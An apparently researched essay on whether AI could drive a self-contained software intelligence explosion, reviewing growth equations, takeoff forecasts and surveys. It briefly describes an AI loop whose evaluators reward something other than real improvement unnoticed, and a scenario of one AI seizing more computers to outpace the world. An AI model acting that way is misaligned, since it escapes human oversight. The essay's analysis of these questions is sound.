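Some less glamorous work is also hard to automate. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Finding out why a training run went wrong can mean checking the data, the code and the chips, with no score to measure progress.

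The set of tasks that are hard for AI has changed quickly. *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, May 2025) described models that beat most engineers on narrow coding tasks but needed "a very short leash". By August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research work with only high-level supervision. This is a reason to doubt any fixed list of tasks that only humans can do, but it doesn't show that AI will eventually be able to do them all.

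### When AI improves only part of the system

If AI can improve only one of two procedures in training, the other eventually accounts for most of the compute and the growth spurt ends. Cunningham and colleagues write this case as:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two procedures. If both start at 1, A is 0.5. If AI improves only the second procedure, A can never exceed 1, so overall efficiency can at most double.

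The limit is higher if AI can improve the more expensive procedure. If the first procedure uses 5 units of compute out of 100 and the second uses 95, improving the second could raise efficiency up to 20-fold, but progress would stop accelerating long before that. If the second procedure has the same values as the earlier example of an accelerating loop (λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4), the growth rate of overall efficiency peaks at just 7% above its starting level, when efficiency has risen only 2.5-fold. The growth rate returns to its starting level after a roughly fivefold improvement, and is about a third below it after a tenfold improvement.

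Someone who measured the loop early would correctly find that it was accelerating and might wrongly expect it to continue.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to test, such as making a trained model run faster or getting better answers from it. They expect it to help less with new network designs, which take more resources to test.

### Checks and training data

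A loop can produce its own training data most easily where a computer can check the answers. Suppose a model solves each problem of a certain kind on 5% of its attempts. If it makes 64 independent attempts at each problem, it will solve about 96% of them at least once. A checking program picks out the correct solutions, and the company trains the next model on them. This data is much better than the model's usual work, and no outside expert had to write it.

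The check has to be very reliable. Suppose 5 of every 100 attempts are right, and the program accepts all of those plus 5% of the wrong answers. It then passes 5 right answers and almost 5 wrong ones, so nearly half the new training data is false.

Models have done badly at improving themselves without any outside check. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang review several examples. In Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers, the gains stop after a few rounds. Another study found that models with no outside feedback could not reliably correct their own reasoning and often did worse after revising it. In model collapse, each generation of models trains on the output of earlier ones, and the data gradually loses its variety.

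Research on model collapse mainly concerns training on unfiltered text, so it does not prove that AI cannot train on its own output. Checking that output adds information the model lacked, namely which of its attempts were right. Chan and colleagues note that recent progress in math and coding has relied on this combination of synthetic data and checking.

AI companies need such methods because human writing is running short. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for models that outperform them. But Cunningham and colleagues mention an argument that data may never become the limit, because most past progress let models learn more from the same data. This argument relies on the 2024 analysis that Ho now considers weak evidence.

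People still do much of the work of creating training tasks. Mechanize, a company that produces them, describes engineers who write little code and spend most of their time prompting coding agents, so AI already does part of this work. The company also expects tasks to become complex enough to need whole teams of engineers. AI may therefore reduce the human work needed for a task of a given difficulty while tasks get harder, and it is unclear which effect will be larger.

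The loop also needs new tests. Once every model gets nearly full marks on a test, it no longer shows which changes help, and someone has to write a harder one. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang observe that even the most sophisticated self-improving systems depend on benchmarks and criteria that people wrote. One recent exception, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, develops its evaluators and agents together. The danger is that the evaluators could come to reward something other than real improvement, with nobody outside the loop to notice.

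AI research is unusually well suited to machine checking, because an agent can change some training code and measure whether a small model learns faster. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where feedback may be slower, noisier or more expensive. A thousand AI biologists could propose a thousand treatments in an afternoon, but testing them would still depend on how fast cells grow and patients recover. A company might therefore need laboratories and patients, which are outside the loop, to make its AI much better at biology, but it could make its AI better at AI research without them.

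### Narrow and broad acceleration

AI research could therefore accelerate while progress in fields such as biology does not. Cunningham and colleagues use "narrow" for the abilities that improve algorithms and "broad" for those that determine economic output.

Whether the broad ones accelerate too depends on how much they gain from better algorithms. Call the percentage gain in broad capabilities from a 1% gain in efficiency the pass-through. Broad capabilities accelerate if:

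(total feedback) + (percentage change in the pass-through when efficiency rises by 1%) > 1

With total feedback of 1.2, as in the accelerating example, broad capabilities can accelerate as long as the pass-through falls by less than 0.2% for each 1% gain in efficiency, or about 13% for each doubling. If it falls by a fifth with each doubling, the sum drops to about 0.9, below the 1 needed for acceleration. Progress in broad capabilities would then slow down even while algorithmic progress sped up.

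Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. It would probably extend beyond AI research to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. They imagine solutions to old mathematical problems and new materials from computational chemistry, alongside slow progress in messier fields. They admit that dividing acceleration cleanly into narrow and broad is a strong simplification.

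Discoveries in the narrow loop could also help outside it. An AI trying only to raise benchmark scores might find an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that lets a model keep updating its weights while people use it. If a model could learn as much biology from a tenth of the experiments, slow laboratories would hold it back much less. Human researchers have long looked for such algorithms, so they plausibly exist, but nobody knows how hard they are to find.

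The loop might also depend on broad capabilities. Choosing a good research direction may be one of these, closer to judgement in business or science than to speeding up code. The loop would then produce another growth spurt, quickly making the improvements it could check and then stalling until better judgement was available. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet combined their model of narrow capabilities with their model of spurts, and no measurement shows which of these outcomes is more likely.

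### Does the system have to understand itself?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang instead suggest that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can represent and simulate its own workings, an ability they call introspection.

Their argument starts with the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the late 1940s studied how a machine could build another machine. Factory machines make things simpler than themselves, while living things can have descendants more complex than they are. Von Neumann thought that machines below a critical level of complexity build simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. His design for a self-reproducing machine had two parts, a working machine and a tape that described it. The working machine builds a new one from the description and then gives it a copy of the tape.

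Computer programs can do something similar. A quine is a program that prints its own source code. It contains text and instructions to print that text twice, once as instructions and once in quotation marks, so it doesn't need an endless series of copies inside copies. Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that programs in general can obtain their own code and do anything with it that a program can do. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use this to construct a program that simulates itself. The program could use the simulation to examine a change before making it.

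They then suggest that language models face a similar threshold. A model below it could still improve, but only partly, or with outside help, or at the risk of getting worse. They judge from their review of experiments that current models are below it. These models show some ability to monitor themselves, but there is no evidence that they have full access to their own weights and mechanisms.

The mathematics shows that a self-describing program can exist, but not that such a program would find useful improvements or that a system without introspection must stall. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang present the threshold as a hypothesis based on an analogy, and they have no measure of complexity that would locate it.

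The hypothesis also fits a single model that rewrites itself better than it fits an AI company. The company's agents can read complete files of the model's weights, training code and experiment records, so the research operation as a whole already has something like von Neumann's tape. Nobody can work out from the weights what a given edit would do, but human researchers have greatly improved language models without that understanding, by training new versions and testing them. Evolution also works without such understanding. A bacterium copies its DNA without simulating itself, and the variants that survive and reproduce best become more common.

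Testing can apparently replace introspection, at least up to the level of today's models. If so, a self-contained loop needs good tests more than it needs introspection. Introspection would matter more if a model had to edit its own weights directly, or if training and testing each new version became too expensive.

### One project or a whole economy?

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI project could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The two also debated live in June 2011, according to LessWrong's guide to the book.

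Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him explaining that "fast" meant weeks or hours, and that the AI would be far smarter than anything else around. It could soon deliver technology that would take people decades to develop. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. In the summary of his view in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, many people invent and improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each becomes a starting point for others, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

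Part of this disagreement concerns self-containment. Any project today starts with a great deal that others have made, including published research, programming tools and the text of the internet. Its loop can still be self-contained, because the project already has these things. Hanson's picture is an obstacle only if the project also needs new outside contributions, and needs more of them as it speeds up.

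AI development so far looks more like what Hanson described than what Yudkowsky described. AI companies have needed many contributions from outside, including training data from experts and inventions such as the transformer and Muon. No company has pulled far ahead, either. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

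However, the past record comes from a period when people did the research. A company that could run millions of AI researchers on its own chips might have roughly as many contributors as a whole economy, although copies of one model may share the same blind spots. A short lead could also matter much more if the leader sped up and its rivals did not. At ten times today's pace, the leader would make more than three years' worth of today's progress in four months.

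A small project is also less likely to surprise an otherwise unchanged world because AI research includes some difficult work. By the time AI can do all of it, AI will probably be better than people at many other jobs too, and the economy will already have begun to change. Yudkowsky's scenario would then be less sudden but still possible, since one company's loop could become self-contained at that point.

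### Loops through revenue and chips

Davidson and colleagues model a process closer to Hanson's, in which several kinds of research contribute to each other and economic growth funds more research.

Two feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth alone can do so together, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.9% and chip progress by 0.2%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up software progress by 0.3% and chip progress by 0.7%. To accelerate alone, a sector's effect on itself would have to exceed 1%, so software falls short by 0.1 and chips by 0.3. Together, they accelerate if the product of the two cross-effects exceeds the product of the two shortfalls. Here the cross-effects multiply to 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and the shortfalls to 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so progress in both sectors speeds up. If software helped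 chip research only a quarter as much, the product of the cross-effects would be 0.015, and progress in both would fade.

In the paper's simulation, which follows recent trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years even though AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. The six-year figure should not be taken literally, because the model is simple and the trends are uncertain. The more interesting finding is that growth exploded in the model with so little automation outside software.

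Whether such a loop counts as self-contained depends on what it includes. A single company's revenue loop is not self-contained, because the company needs customers to pay, factories to make chips and utilities to supply more power. The world economy includes all of these. A loop that includes more needs fewer outside inputs, but each cycle takes longer.

Forethought puts the chance that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at 50% for software, about 65% for better chips and about 80% for more chips. These are judgements, but the order makes sense because better software always requires new ideas, while a factory system that can copy itself can double its output without them.

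The economic loop can run without progress in algorithms, because revenue can pay for larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this is already happening at individual companies. But they note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, so the loop currently depends on investors' expectations as well as revenue.

In the wider economy, the link from better AI to higher output is still weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Local opposition is another obstacle, which led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A software loop on existing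 chips would avoid both problems, which is one reason self-containment matters.

### A checklist

To be self-contained, a software loop would have to learn enough from experiments on the chips it already has and also meet all of the following conditions. It comes closest on training data for math and code, and is probably furthest away on judging open-ended research.

| Condition | Evidence that AI could meet it | Evidence against, or missing |
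|---|---|---|
| Each improvement needs less and less human work | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research work in August 2026, up from 1% in March | Nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation longest |
| AI chooses good problems and judges the results | Reviewers rate AI's research ideas highly | Agents dropped promising ideas after weak tests |
| AI improves every part of the software that uses much compute | Agents have improved scaffolds, chip code and training code | Most of the gains are in work that is cheap to check |
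| The loop makes its own training data | Checked synthetic data works in math and coding | People still help to create training tasks, and some fields need real-world experiments |
| The loop makes its own tests | One recent system develops evaluators and agents together | Nearly all systems rely on benchmarks that people wrote |
| The loop finds enough new ideas without outsiders | A company could run millions of AI researchers | Companies have relied on inventions from elsewhere, and copies of one model may think alike |

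## How fast and how far do the models say it would go?

Several groups have estimated how much faster AI would improve if a company automated all of its AI research and its loop met these conditions. They have also estimated how much better AI could get before software reached its limits. Their estimates rest largely on judgement.

### A simulation with no new chips

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, 2025) simulates a company from the moment it fully automates its AI research. The company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are just as capable and think 30 times as fast, so it has 900 times as much research labour. Its stock of chips stays fixed from then on, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe.

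Software progress immediately jumps to a faster pace. After that, each doubling of the software takes the following multiple of the time the last one took:

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

As before, each software doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1. The other parameter, p, is how many times the pace of research doubles when the number of researchers doubles. Forethought's central value for p is 0.3, so ten times as many researchers would make research about twice as fast. The value of r falls by a fixed amount with every software doubling and reaches zero when the software can't get any better.

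This r is already adjusted for a fixed supply of experimental compute, because its formula treats labour as only half of research effort. Forethought's central value of 1.2 therefore corresponds to an ordinary ratio, λ/β, of 2.4.

The size of the initial jump is mostly a guess. Five AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress with this much extra labour, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Forethought assumes that chips account for half of normal progress, so it doubled this figure to get 10 for software alone. When the same researchers estimated each source of the gain separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the combined figure was 28. A simple economic formula gave 15, by multiplying a gain of 2.8 from having 30 times as many researchers by a gain of 5.5 from making each one 30 times as fast. Forethought chose a lower central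 value, 8, because weaker AI systems would probably have made many of the easy improvements already.

Forethought's estimate of r starts from the 1.4 measured for image recognition and makes five adjustments. Forethought doubled it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raised it to 4 to include post-training. It then lowered the estimate to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer invent methods for ever larger training runs. Finally, it subtracted 0.5 for the progress that people and AI would make before full automation. The result, 1.2, is close to the original measurement only because large upward and downward adjustments happened to nearly cancel out.

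The table shows the range for each parameter. The last column, calculated from the simulation's equations, shows how much progress happens in the fastest year when that parameter is at the bottom or top of its range and the others are at their central values. One year of progress is the amount AI made in a typical recent year from software and chips together.

| Parameter | Low, central and high values | Basis | Years of progress in the fastest year |
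|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2, 8, 32 | Small surveys and judgement | 1.3 to 6.7 |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4, 1.2, 3.6 | One measurement, heavily adjusted | 1 to 11 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress | 6, 11, 16 | Judgement | 3.4 to 5.2 |
| Gain in pace from more researchers, p | 0.15, 0.3, 0.6 | Judgement | 4.3 to 4.6 |

The initial speed-up and r matter most. With every parameter at its central value, the company makes about 4.4 years of progress in the first year, but most of that comes from the initial jump. Software progress starts at 8 times its old pace, peaks at nearly 11 times within five months, and then slows as r falls below 1. If it had stayed at 8 times the old pace, the company would still have made four years of progress.

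To turn these ranges into probabilities, Forethought ran the simulation many times with randomly chosen values.

| Amount of progress | Chance of fitting it into a year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

It took three years of progress to get from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT, and another three to get to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The company would start with AI researchers who already matched top experts, so three more years of progress would take them well beyond human ability in many fields. Forethought also cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that six years of progress might mean about 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable.

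Forethought advises readers to trust at most one significant figure in these percentages. The percentages describe only what would happen after full automation and don't measure how likely that is. A year's progress means a year at the pace of about 2020 to 2024. If AI has already doubled the pace of research at some companies, as METR estimated for Anthropic, part of the speed-up would come before the simulation starts.

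Forethought tried making its model more realistic in two ways. In the first version, the company has to keep shortening its training runs as progress speeds up, and gives up one extra doubling of software each time the pace doubles. This hardly changes the results. In the second, AI gradually speeds up research over the five years before full automation. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 18% to 32%, but Forethought attributes the increase to the higher values it used for r and the distance to the limits.

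### Tenfold in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues give a simpler example, in which AI does all the research but starts at today's pace. All of the acceleration therefore comes from the feedback loop.

They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, or an r of about 1.4. Each doubling of the software then raises its growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. The pace becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine of them take:

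4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then the software is about 500 times as good as at the start. The calculation leaves out the limits of software, which probably matters little because Forethought estimates that much larger improvements are possible. It also leaves out shortages of compute and data, which matters much more. Finally, it keeps r fixed, although the 90% intervals for r in two of the three areas extend below 1.

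The speed of the acceleration also depends on an unusually high λ of 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never duplicated each other's work and also made each other more productive. With Forethought's value of 0.6 and the same r, the pace of progress would take about three years to rise tenfold.

### How long would people have needed?

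*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses a different method. It is part of the research behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes far better than people at every cognitive task by the end of 2027. The forecast divides the path to that level into milestones. For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how many years human researchers would need without AI help or more chips, then divided that by how much AI would speed up the work. Because AI improves along the way, their simulation raises the speed-up gradually from one milestone to the next.

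The first milestone is a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the programming in AI research as well as the best human programmer, but faster, and that is cheap enough to run in many copies. The second is an AI that matches the best human researchers at every part of AI research, and the third is an AI far better than any of them.

| Step | Years people would need (80% interval) | AI speed-up from start to end | Resulting time |
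|---|---|---|---|
| From coder to best human researcher | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 times | About 4 months |
| From best researcher to far better | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 times | About 4 months |
| From far better at research to far better at everything | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 times | About 2 months |

On the central estimates, AI would do more than a century of human research in about a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland had little confidence in these estimates. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, their 80% interval for the final milestone ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

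Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the figure of 19 years by supposing that people would need 10 years to build an AI as good as a typical researcher at a leading company, and another 5 to match the best one. Total research effort would then have grown by half, from 10 years to 15. They defined the next step as twice as large, so effort would have to grow by half two more times, to about 34 years, or 19 more years of work. If matching the best researcher took 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60 years.

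Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the 25-fold speed-up in three ways. Two methods based on small surveys gave 24 and 26, while multiplying a list of separate gains gave 417, which they rejected as too high. The later figure of 250 depends on the survey that Davidson also cites, about a company whose researchers were all as good as its best one. From the typical answer, they used only the factor of 3.25 for better choice of experiments, and they assumed that AI could go beyond the best human by two further gains of the same size.

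The method's main weakness is that nobody can check how long people would take to build something far better than themselves. The method divides a guess at that time by a guess at the speed-up, so the result is also a guess, and the simulation left out any uncertainty about the speed-ups. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which they consider unavoidable because there is too little evidence.

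The same month, AI Futures (2025), the group behind the scenario, replaced the model with one that focuses on how quickly AI's research taste improves. The old model's central forecast implied that each doubling of AI's contribution to the pace of research would take about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model, with Lifland's settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only research taste improves. Doublings get shorter, creating a runaway loop, in 38% of the simulations, and 17% are at least as fast as the old central forecast.

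This doesn't rule out a fast transition, because the new model also includes growing compute. Lifland gave a 30% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. Both figures are higher than the model's results because he thought it left out some routes to faster progress, such as research that needs less compute. Kokotajlo trusted the model's estimate of the transition's speed less than its estimate of the start date.

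AI Futures also corrected its forecast of that date. The old model left out the growing difficulty of improving software and the compute needed for experiments, and a bug exaggerated the help from early AI systems. Fixing these problems and making other changes moved the central forecast for the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the forecast then moved part of the way back, with Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding going from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

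When *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, its dates were already earlier than some of its authors' median forecasts. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but that median had moved later by publication. The team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years.

### How much better could software get?

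Software can't improve forever on fixed hardware. For example, no program will ever make a pocket calculator think as well as a top scientist. Forethought estimates how much room for improvement is left by comparing AI training with human learning, then asking how much better than a human brain a learning system could be.

Forethought estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 calculations over a lifetime of learning. It assumes that the first AI able to automate research will take 10^28 calculations to train, which would make it 10,000 times less efficient than the brain. Both numbers are very uncertain, so Forethought allows for a gap of anywhere from 100 to a million times.

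Human learning isn't perfect either, and Forethought lists seven ways to improve on it.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time on relevant subjects | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
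| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Fundamentally better learning methods | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between minds | 3 to 10 times |

The largest item comes from applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain. Under that rule, a network should train on about 20 pieces of data per weight. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one a second. If the rule held for brains, a smaller network trained on far more data could perform as well with 10,000 to 100,000 times fewer calculations. But a brain may learn quite differently from a language model, and a piece of its data may contain much more information than a token.

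Multiplied together, the low figures give about 7,000 and the high ones about 90 trillion. Forethought reduced the upper figure to 10 billion, partly because some of the gains may overlap. Including the gap between AI and human learning brings the total improvement to between a million and 10^16 times. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Forethought equates this to 6 to 16 years of progress.

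These gains would be far larger than any researchers had measured. The best example Forethought found was a 100-fold improvement over three years in training a model as good as GPT-2. This gap is a reason for caution, but nobody has reached the limit, so past gains can't show where it is.

Other estimates of the limit differ by a factor of 100 million. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that GATE, a model from Epoch AI, limits software to 10,000 times its present efficiency by default, while an earlier model by Davidson allows a trillion times. Much smaller disagreements can multiply into a gap this large. Two people who differed by a factor of 14 on each of seven gains would end up about 100 million times apart.

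The answer also depends on how improvement is measured. One measure is how much less compute the new software needs for existing tasks. Another is how much more compute the old software would need to match the new. On the second measure, the improvement is infinite if no amount of compute would let the old software match the new. Kokotajlo and Lifland illustrate this with the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess programs. They therefore expect more room for progress than someone who uses only the first measure.

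The limit on software improvement affects how far progress could go more than it affects the first few months. Suppose software could improve only 10,000-fold after full automation. With Forethought's other central values, the company would still make almost three years of progress in the first year, but only about one more year's worth would be possible after that. Making ten years of progress in one year would require room for at least a ten-billion-fold improvement.

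### What forecasters expect

People can also forecast an acceleration without a model. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) questioned 8 people with experience of AI research or forecasting and 10 "superforecasters" with strong records on other questions. It asked for the probability of a threefold acceleration, meaning that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

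The question covers growth in chips as well as software, so a yes would not prove that a software loop had occurred. But both groups thought growth in physical compute was unlikely to accelerate much, and that post-training was the part of AI development most likely to speed up.

METR also asked how the answers would change if tests showed AI outperforming people at month-long, open-ended research projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. METR calls these results only suggestive. There were 18 participants, the experts were not representative of the field, and some people seem to have understood the question differently. The survey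 dates from August 2025, before most of the evidence appeared that AI was speeding up research at the leading companies.

The 20% may be consistent with Forethought's 57%, which assumes that full automation has already happened. Someone who accepted the 57% and thought there was a one-in-three chance of full automation early enough would put the chance of such an acceleration before 2029 at about 19%.

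In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave about a 60% chance that a leading AI model would be able to train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. If asked for a figure for 2027, he would say 30%. He based the forecast mainly on public evidence. It concerns an earlier step, what AI will be able to do, so it could come true without any lasting acceleration.

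Clark thinks AI can already automate much, and perhaps all, of the engineering in AI development. Like his company, he believes most progress requires few radically new ideas. But he also cites a test in which AI agents try to improve small language models through post-training. In April 2026 the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by people.

The main reason Clark does not expect full automation sooner is that AI has not yet shown much of the creativity he thinks research sometimes needs. If full automation has not happened by the end of 2028, he expects to conclude that current methods have a fundamental flaw and that people will have to invent something new.

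## What theory is missing to predict the rate?

Forecasts of a software explosion rely heavily on judgement because no theory yet connects better AI to faster research. Researchers disagree about how to put intelligence on a scale, and they don't know how much a more intelligent AI would speed up its own improvement. Their models also assume a particular form of equation, and most leave out the generation time, which is the time each round of self-improvement takes.

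### Chess on two scales

A claim that intelligence will grow exponentially means little without a scale for measuring intelligence. Even in chess, which has a well-established rating system, the choice of scale affects whether progress looks exponential. In the Elo system, a 400-point lead gives the stronger player odds of about 10 to 1 (ignoring draws). Suppose a program gains 400 points every ten years. Its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating its original version grow exponentially, from even to 10 to 1, then 100 to 1, then 1,000 to 1.

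Ord explains that an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of another measure of playing strength, on which the odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths. The same games therefore show chess programs improving linearly on the Elo scale and exponentially on the other. Papers sometimes contrast chess with other fields because of this linear improvement, though they could equally well call it exponential.

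People also disagree about what to measure for general intelligence. A benchmark score is the share of its tasks that an AI completes, so someone has to decide how much math should count relative to law. The AI researcher François Chollet would instead measure how little data and compute a system needs to learn something new. A model that had practised every task on a benchmark could do very well on the benchmark and badly on Chollet's measure.

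Whether an AI's progress is faster than exponential depends on the scale used to measure its intelligence, because a measure may grow faster than any exponential while its logarithm grows much more slowly. Switching to the logarithm doesn't change whether growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date, because if a measure passes every limit by some date, its logarithm does too.

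That agreement no longer holds if one of the scales has a maximum, as in Hutter's chess example. If an AI never failed at its tasks, its reliability would be 100% and its average number of tasks between failures would be infinite, but nothing impossible would have happened. Ord compares this to a 1916 description of black holes in which the equations broke down at the edge of the hole. Physicists took decades to establish that only the coordinates caused the problem.

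METR's time horizon is similar. An AI that never failed at the kind of computer work METR tests would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning on the job.

Most modellers avoid these problems by tracking efficiency, which has a natural unit. Halving the compute for a task means the same thing whether the AI is weak or strong. But their equations describe growth in the number of AIs doing research, and adding more AIs can't always make up for a lack of ability. A billion copies of GPT-2 would probably discover very little. The models avoid this extreme case by starting with an AI that can already do a human researcher's job, but they don't capture what would change once the AI became much better than human researchers. Ord writes that nobody has yet modelled an actual explosion of intelligence.

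### What does more intelligence buy?

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated this gap as the central problem. He used the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for how much intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself, and compared the AI to an investor who puts the profits back into the business.

He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942. The pile's behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. The physicist Enrico Fermi calculated beforehand that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. He could do this because he understood how neutrons and uranium atoms behave. Nobody understands intelligence well enough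 to make a similar calculation for AI.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", most problems need exponentially more thought for each further gain, so even millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only a little more than one. In a "combustion", a view he attributed roughly to Hanson, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "explosion", one AI improves its own programs or obtains more computers so quickly that it doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy.

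Historical evidence supports different answers. Giving a chess program exponentially more computing power raises its Elo rating only linearly, which seems to support the fizzle. But better programming also raises ratings. Deep Blue was rated around 2,700, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. The human cortex is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and Yudkowsky thought that people got much more than a fourfold return on it. Scientists also publish exponentially more papers than before, yet he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

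He concluded that no single law of growth covered all these cases, and that picking a favourite example would settle nothing. He wanted each side to write a causal model that fitted all the cases at once, so that evidence could rule some models out. For chess, such a model would describe how ratings depend on computing power and programmers' time, instead of just extending a graph of ratings over the years.

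Economists have since done part of this work by estimating the returns to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues come closest to Yudkowsky's question, with an estimate that one extra point on the ECI raises research productivity by about 9%.

That is a rough answer for AI systems that assist human researchers. We can learn little from it about systems that are better than any researcher, because the estimate comes entirely from models that people supervise. No theory predicts how the gain per point will change as AI improves, so forecasters have to guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, guessed how far AI could surpass the best human at choosing experiments, although nobody has ever observed a researcher that good.

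### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Even with an agreed scale and a reliable estimate of today's returns, a forecaster would still have to assume how the returns change as AI improves. The Jones equation makes the speed of progress proportional to a power of A, so A reaches infinity at a finite date if the exponent is above 1.

The date depends heavily on the exponent. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) solves the equation for different values. From the same starting point, the date is ten times as far away with an exponent of 1.1 as with an exponent of 2, and 100 times as far away with an exponent of 1.01. No existing estimate of research returns could distinguish 1.01 from 1.1.

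Using a power of A also creates the impression that all growth faster than exponential must be singular. Ord shows that this is false with the equation:

dA/dt = A × log A

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of log A. The growth rate of A is also the speed at which log A rises, so if x stands for log A, then dx/dt = x. This means that x grows exponentially, and A is the exponential of an exponential:

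A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

A might grow from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million over equal time intervals, with the number of zeros doubling at each step. It eventually overtakes every exponential, but it remains finite at every point in time.

Each doubling of A raises log A by the same amount, so the growth rate rises in equal steps, and successive doublings take roughly 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 as long as the first. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinite time. With a power above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the total time is finite.

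The general test is an integral. If f(A) is the speed of progress when efficiency is A, the time from A₀ to infinity is:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Growth is singular if this integral is finite and f(A) is always positive. The integral is infinite when f(A) is A × log A but finite when it is A × (log A)². These two functions would be very hard to tell apart in data about AI research.

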